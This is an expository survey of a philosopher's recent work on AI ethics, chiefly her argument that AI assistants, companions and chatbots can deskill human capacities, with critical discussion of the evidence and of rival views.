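Part of the grant was for a postdoctoral researcher. The position, advertised in June 2024 as *Post-doctoral fellow in AI Ethics*, was to last six to eight months and end by February 2025. The researcher would help develop a way of judging whether AI tools are good for people and help prepare an embedded ethics module for computer science courses at Notre Dame and the Technion. The module would have brought Ferdman's theory of flourishing into her teaching.

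In August 2025 Ferdman advertised a longer post, shared between her department and the Neaman Institute. It was for one year, with a possible second, and had two lines of research. The first was to develop a common vocabulary for the ethics of technology, including how moral responsibility applies to innovation. The second was to combine political philosophy with virtue ethics to study what people collectively owe each other if everyone is to flourish. This second line returns to the question of her 2019 paper on the basic structure, and adds the question of what agency, joint action and skill mean when technology is changing them. The department's list of postdoctoral fellows includes nobody with Ferdman as adviser, so it is unclear whether anyone took the post.

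### A round table on AI in universities

On 17 May 2026, Ferdman took part in a Neaman Institute meeting where researchers in law, philosophy, technology and education discussed AI in higher education. She co-wrote the resulting report, *Ethical Aspects of Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Salzberger, Ferdman and colleagues, 2026), published in Hebrew that August. It develops the discussion into an argument about academic norms, the purpose of universities and the meaning of expertise, but has no formal list of recommendations. Its most concrete proposal, which had broad support at the meeting, is that researchers and students attach a full record of their exchanges with AI to the work they submit. The report presents this as a minimum condition for honesty, not as a solution.

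Some participants thought the existing rules had already collapsed. Niva Elkin-Koren, a legal scholar, argued that peer review cannot keep up because AI has made academic work very easy to produce, while evaluating it still takes a lot of effort. Eldar Haber, another legal scholar, described writing a 70-page article in nine hours with AI agents. The philosopher Arnon Keren doubted that new norms would develop by themselves, as they did after the invention of printing, because the technology is changing too fast. The physicist Erez Braun thought universities first had to decide what they are for.

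Ferdman's own contribution was to describe the problem as one of "epistemic trust" instead of academic integrity. She uses the term for the conditions under which researchers can rely on each other's results and judgement. A university can investigate and punish a particular breach of integrity, but a loss of trust affects the whole system, and in her view disclosure, detection and punishment cannot repair it.

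If she is right, the proposed record of AI use would show readers how much of an article came from a machine, but not whether the author understood it. Elkin-Koren's point about the effort required applies here too, because somebody would have to read the records, and a reviewer who has no time for a 70-page article is unlikely to read the exchanges that produced it.

Drawing on several participants' remarks, the authors also suggest that expertise will depend less on doing a task and more on choosing good questions, judging a machine's output and taking responsibility for the result. But people usually learn to judge work by doing it, so students who leave the work to AI might have to take responsibility for results they never learned to judge. Yuval Dror, a sociologist, told the meeting that there is no learning without effort, and that universities should distinguish AI that makes students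 work harder from AI that does the work for them.

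## Papers on AI and the loss of human capacities, 2025 and 2026

Ferdman only sketched how people might lose basic capacities to technology in her reply to Wittingslow. She gives the full argument in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, which appeared online in *AI & Society* in November 2025. Her other recent papers on AI are about tedious chores, companionship, political debate and moral advice.

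### Crafts and capacities

Ferdman begins with Socrates, who warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken people's memory. She accepts that losing a skill to technology is often harmless, because someone who no longer has to weave baskets or write computer code has time to learn something else. But she thinks the capacities to know, create, be sociable and exercise the will are different, because a good life consists in using them. She therefore considers the deskilling of these capacities always a cause for worry. She leaves the capacity to use the body out of this paper.

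People use a capacity only through particular skills, which makes it hard to tell when a capacity has been lost. In an essay that Bownds (2025) reposted, Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that literacy dulled feats of memory but created new powers of analysis. Memory is surely part of the capacity to know, so readers lost one way of using that capacity and gained another. The same could happen with AI. To find out, we would have to look at how people use their minds once they stop doing the old task. Much of Ferdman's argument is about why they may use them too little.

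*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) instead argues that people should keep the skills that make them autonomous, such as making informed decisions about their lives and taking part in democracy. Both this account and Ferdman's give reasons against letting a language model choose whom to date. They differ over skills such as composing music, because a person who cannot compose can still vote and run her own life, while Ferdman would count a general loss of creativity as bad in itself. The appeal to autonomy has a political advantage because liberals who reject perfectionism can accept it.

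### How people acquire a capacity

Drawing on the philosophy of skill, Ferdman argues that a skilled person controls an activity, which includes deciding to begin it and adjusting it along the way. A habit is a response to a trigger, such as picking up the phone whenever it buzzes. It takes skill to notice that a friend has gone quiet, decide to call, and change the subject when she sounds upset.

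People gain this control through habituation, including its mistakes and disappointments. They also need other people. A good mentor shows a novice how to do something and why it is worth doing well, until the novice cares about it too. Families, colleagues and fellow citizens can do the same for each other. Ferdman thinks this works best in person, because another person's voice and gaze make us spontaneously recognise that they matter morally, which takes more effort online.

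The process can also run in reverse. People who learn something superficially never discover what is good about doing it well, so they have little reason to improve. If enough people stop at that level, the next generation has fewer mentors.

The claim about physical presence is the most doubtful step. Many people have learned to love mathematics or poetry from authors they never met. Ferdman says only that learning to value a skill without meeting anyone is much harder, and she supports this mainly with theories of how people understand each other, not with comparisons of people who learned in different ways.

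### Capacity-hostile environments

Ferdman calls an environment capacity-hostile if it narrows people's opportunities to develop and exercise their capacities. To judge an AI system, she would ask which activities it invites, how far people do them in person, and whether they do them with others. The narrowing is most serious when it is lasting and widespread, and when it discourages people from looking for other ways to use their capacities.

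One mechanism comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." Companies tend to automate routine work and leave the exceptions to people. An insurance clerk may now see only the unusual claims, without the daily practice on ordinary ones that taught earlier clerks to tell the difference.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends virtue and self-reflection, so that people consider how their abilities may be declining, but concedes that no method is certain to work. Ferdman objects that such advice requires users to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Carl Mitcham. Her objection applies even to strong-willed users. If people learn the value of a capacity from others, someone whose surroundings do not value it cannot easily discover that value by reflecting alone. She concludes that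 designers and institutions share the duty with users, and so extends to software her earlier view of what people owe each other.

### Forming a plan and following one

Her main example is the AI personal assistant. Suppose a graduate is choosing between teaching and law. The graduate asks a teacher what the work is like, thinks about what she wants from her life, and considers whether law school would fit with her partner's plans. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, the purpose of plans is to settle on one option and coordinate it with everything else, including other people's plans. The graduate is doing both, which calls on her capacities to know, to be sociable and to create, and on her will to get started.

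If she asks an assistant instead, it proposes law school based on her preferences and past behaviour, helps her refine the plan and breaks it into weekly steps, which she follows. Ferdman thinks the user is now mostly responding to a trigger, so her behaviour is closer to a habit than to a skill. This is a loss even if the plan is good and fits her values. If the plan fails, she can also blame the assistant and miss the chance to learn from the mistake.

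The same applies on a smaller scale to planning a day. Ferdman describes Sunsama, an app that gathers a user's tasks, schedules them, moves them when something overruns and reminds the user to take a break. Each decision it takes over is trivial, but people practise on small decisions before they face large ones. A good human mentor knows when to step back, while an AI assistant is always available and keeps offering more help. Asking a friend for advice is also a way to get to know the friend better.

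Ferdman does not object to using an assistant for a daily schedule or as a sounding board, provided people exercise their capacities elsewhere. She worries about a single assistant that serves as calendar, life coach, moral adviser and companion.

Still, the line between forming and following a plan is less clear than Ferdman needs it to be. The graduate chose to ask the assistant and then revised its answer. In the first version, a friend's chance remark might have given the graduate the idea of law, and that would have been a trigger too. Sunsama has its users set their own priorities, which looks like settling. Executives have long had human secretaries to organise their days, and they do not seem to have forgotten how to plan. The test seems to be whether the user could see what was wrong with a bad plan and make a better one. By that test, the argument is strongest for people who grow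 up with these assistants and have never planned without one, a group Ferdman mentions.

### Better assistants

Ferdman proposes two design changes. The first is to add serendipity to recommendation systems, most of which give people more of what they already like. She would prefer them to include surprising and even uncomfortable suggestions for the user to investigate. The second is an assistant that makes itself unnecessary. It would tell users from the start that its purpose is to help them practise planning, and it would limit the length of sessions and send users back to other people.

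The second proposal follows more directly from her theory. Surprising suggestions still come from the software, and it is unclear why responding to one shows more control than responding to a predictable one. Ferdman answers that users have to investigate a surprise actively, but they can also accept the suggestion without investigating it.

Ferdman considers the objection that automation frees people from drudgery, as the washing machine did. She agrees about the washing machine, but replies that the effects of automation add up. When software takes over writing, searching, navigating, planning and entertainment together, people have fewer activities left in which to make up for what they lose. This is a good reply, but it makes her framework harder to apply, because an app that is harmless by itself may be part of a harmful combination that no single designer controls.

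Another objection is that users can ask for a more demanding assistant. Ferdman replies that few will, especially if they have little experience of planning, and that a model trained to satisfy its users may drift back to popular suggestions even when asked to be more demanding. For the same reason, companies may be reluctant to build assistants that send customers away. In an earlier talk, *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, she called for "a political morality that regulates against 'capacity-hostile' AI environments". The published paper mentions governance but does not propose a particular law.

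### What the evidence shows

One study that Ferdman cites on skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers had expected experience to protect doctors from such a decline.

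This was an observational study, so the researchers did not decide which doctors would be exposed to AI. It can show that detection fell after the software arrived, but not that the software caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes in the patients, the season and longer trends as other possible explanations. Once the centres had the software, they assigned patients at random to examination with or without it, so doctors did not choose who was examined without AI. But this does not make these patients comparable with those examined before the software arrived. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' objection that the two groups differed in ways that affect detection. The critics also note that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain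 if the doctors had become less skilled. The search reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

Even if AI did cause the fall, spotting adenomas is a specialised skill, and Ferdman's distinction allows that a person may lose such a skill without flourishing less, though the loss would harm patients if the software failed. The doctors had also completed their training, while much of her argument concerns people who are still learning. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025), a review she also cites, describes a problem more relevant to learners. It distinguishes the erosion of expertise from "upskilling inhibition", in which AI reduces the opportunities to acquire expertise.

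*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) studies problem-solving outside medicine over three rounds of data collection. The share of participants who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19.0% in the first round to 65.2% in the third, when the rate of consulting AI on difficult problems had reached 74.0%. Part of the paper's evidence for an erosion of skill is participants' confidence that they could solve problems alone and check the AI's answers. But people can lose confidence because they have learned how often they are wrong, which would be an improvement in judgement. A test of unaided performance would be better evidence, but it would still cover only one kind of task, while Ferdman's claim is about capacities people use throughout their lives.

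### Which chores to keep

Andrew Zelny argued that handing many practices over to technology may harm practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in particular circumstances. On this view, people have reason to keep writing letters and doing chores even if they find them tedious, because this protects society's respect for practice. In the deskilling paper, Ferdman cites Zelny to support her claim that following an assistant's plan is worse than forming one's own.

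*Practices Worth Preserving* (2025), a short reply to Zelny in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that not all practices are worth preserving and that people cannot keep up every one of them, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. The deskilling paper suggests that a practice has a stronger claim if it exercises several capacities, involves other people and has no ready substitute. Writing a letter to a grieving friend meets this standard, while washing sheets by hand seems not to. But whether a chore is worth keeping also depends partly on what else happens around it. People once did their laundry at communal washhouses, where they met their neighbours, so the washing machine may have deprived them of some of that contact.

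### AI companions

*Empathetic Large Language Models, the social capacities and human flourishing*, which appeared online in June 2025, concerns people who turn to chatbots for friendship or romance. Ferdman and a co-author, probably Leora Sung of the grant's project team, argue that AI companions, as people now use them, are likely to weaken users' social capacities and may isolate them from people who could become real friends. Ferdman's account of shared experience in the deskilling paper helps to explain why. A chatbot may remember what a user has said and respond in a caring tone, but Ferdman argues that it has no experiences to share, so the two cannot care for each other.

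Other researchers are more hopeful. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, propose that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because AI can simulate empathy without human biases, though they acknowledge serious pitfalls. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the paper, has also defended AI companions for the lonely. According to Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, he argues that real human attention is scarce for most people.

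Much of this disagreement is about what the chatbot replaces. Bloom's argument fits a housebound widower with no visitors, who may lose little by talking to a chatbot and may get some practice at conversation. Ferdman's fits a shy teenager who could make friends at school. The teenager has more to lose, particularly if a companion that never gets bored or offended makes classmates seem like hard work. The paper recommends designing companions as tools for practising social skills that people then use with each other. This would help both, but it would help the widower less because he may have nobody to use those skills with.

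### Public debate and moral advice

Ferdman has also applied the idea of deskilling to politics. *AI, Deskilling, and the Prospects for Public Reason* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025) argues, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, that AI might threaten public reason, in which citizens who disagree justify policies to each other.

Her theory of skill suggests how the threat could arise. A shopkeeper who opposes a new bus lane might ask a chatbot for the argument most likely to persuade commuters, and the commuters might do the same. Both sides may get better arguments than they would have written themselves, but neither has to work out what the other cares about, so neither gets better at it. Whether this matters depends on what public reason is for. If a policy only needs a justification that everyone could accept, it makes no difference who drafted it, and a chatbot may help less eloquent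 citizens to be heard. If citizens also owe each other an effort to understand one another, they cannot delegate that effort to a chatbot. A perfectionist has a further reason to prefer the second view, because arguing with fellow citizens exercises the capacities to know and to be sociable.

Some philosophers have asked whether AI should itself take part in important moral and political decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Common Goods*, a July 2025 talk at the University of Johannesburg, Ferdman (2025) used the work of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to argue that it should not. PhilPeople lists the resulting paper, "AI and Common Goods", as forthcoming in *Topoi*.

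MacIntyre holds that people can work out what is good for them only with others, as parents, colleagues or neighbours, through shared practices. These practices have internal goods, which people can achieve only by taking part. A chess player could win money at many games, but can find the beauty of a chess combination only in chess. Some internal goods are also common goods, which people can achieve only together. Ferdman argues that moral reasoning depends on reflecting with others about such goods, and that AI cannot be a moral agent or adviser because it cannot take part in that reflection.

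The conclusion about advisers is harder to accept than the one about agents, because people take moral advice from books even though books don't take part in anything. Ferdman could answer that the author did, or that a book only offers material for reflection, while an adviser must understand the person's situation. The first answer may also allow AI to be an adviser, since language models learn from what people have written. The second is more promising, but she would have to explain what a system lacks if it can discuss someone's situation in detail and still not understand it.

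Her example of a common good is knowledge, an "epistemic commons" that communities maintain by listening to each other, examining what people say and caring whether it is true. People can ruin it, as they can a shared pasture, by taking what they want from it, which happens when they pursue knowledge for money, fame, power or dopamine. She thinks these goals now dominate social media and the training of AI. She fears that knowledge produced by AI will add distance and distrust between people.
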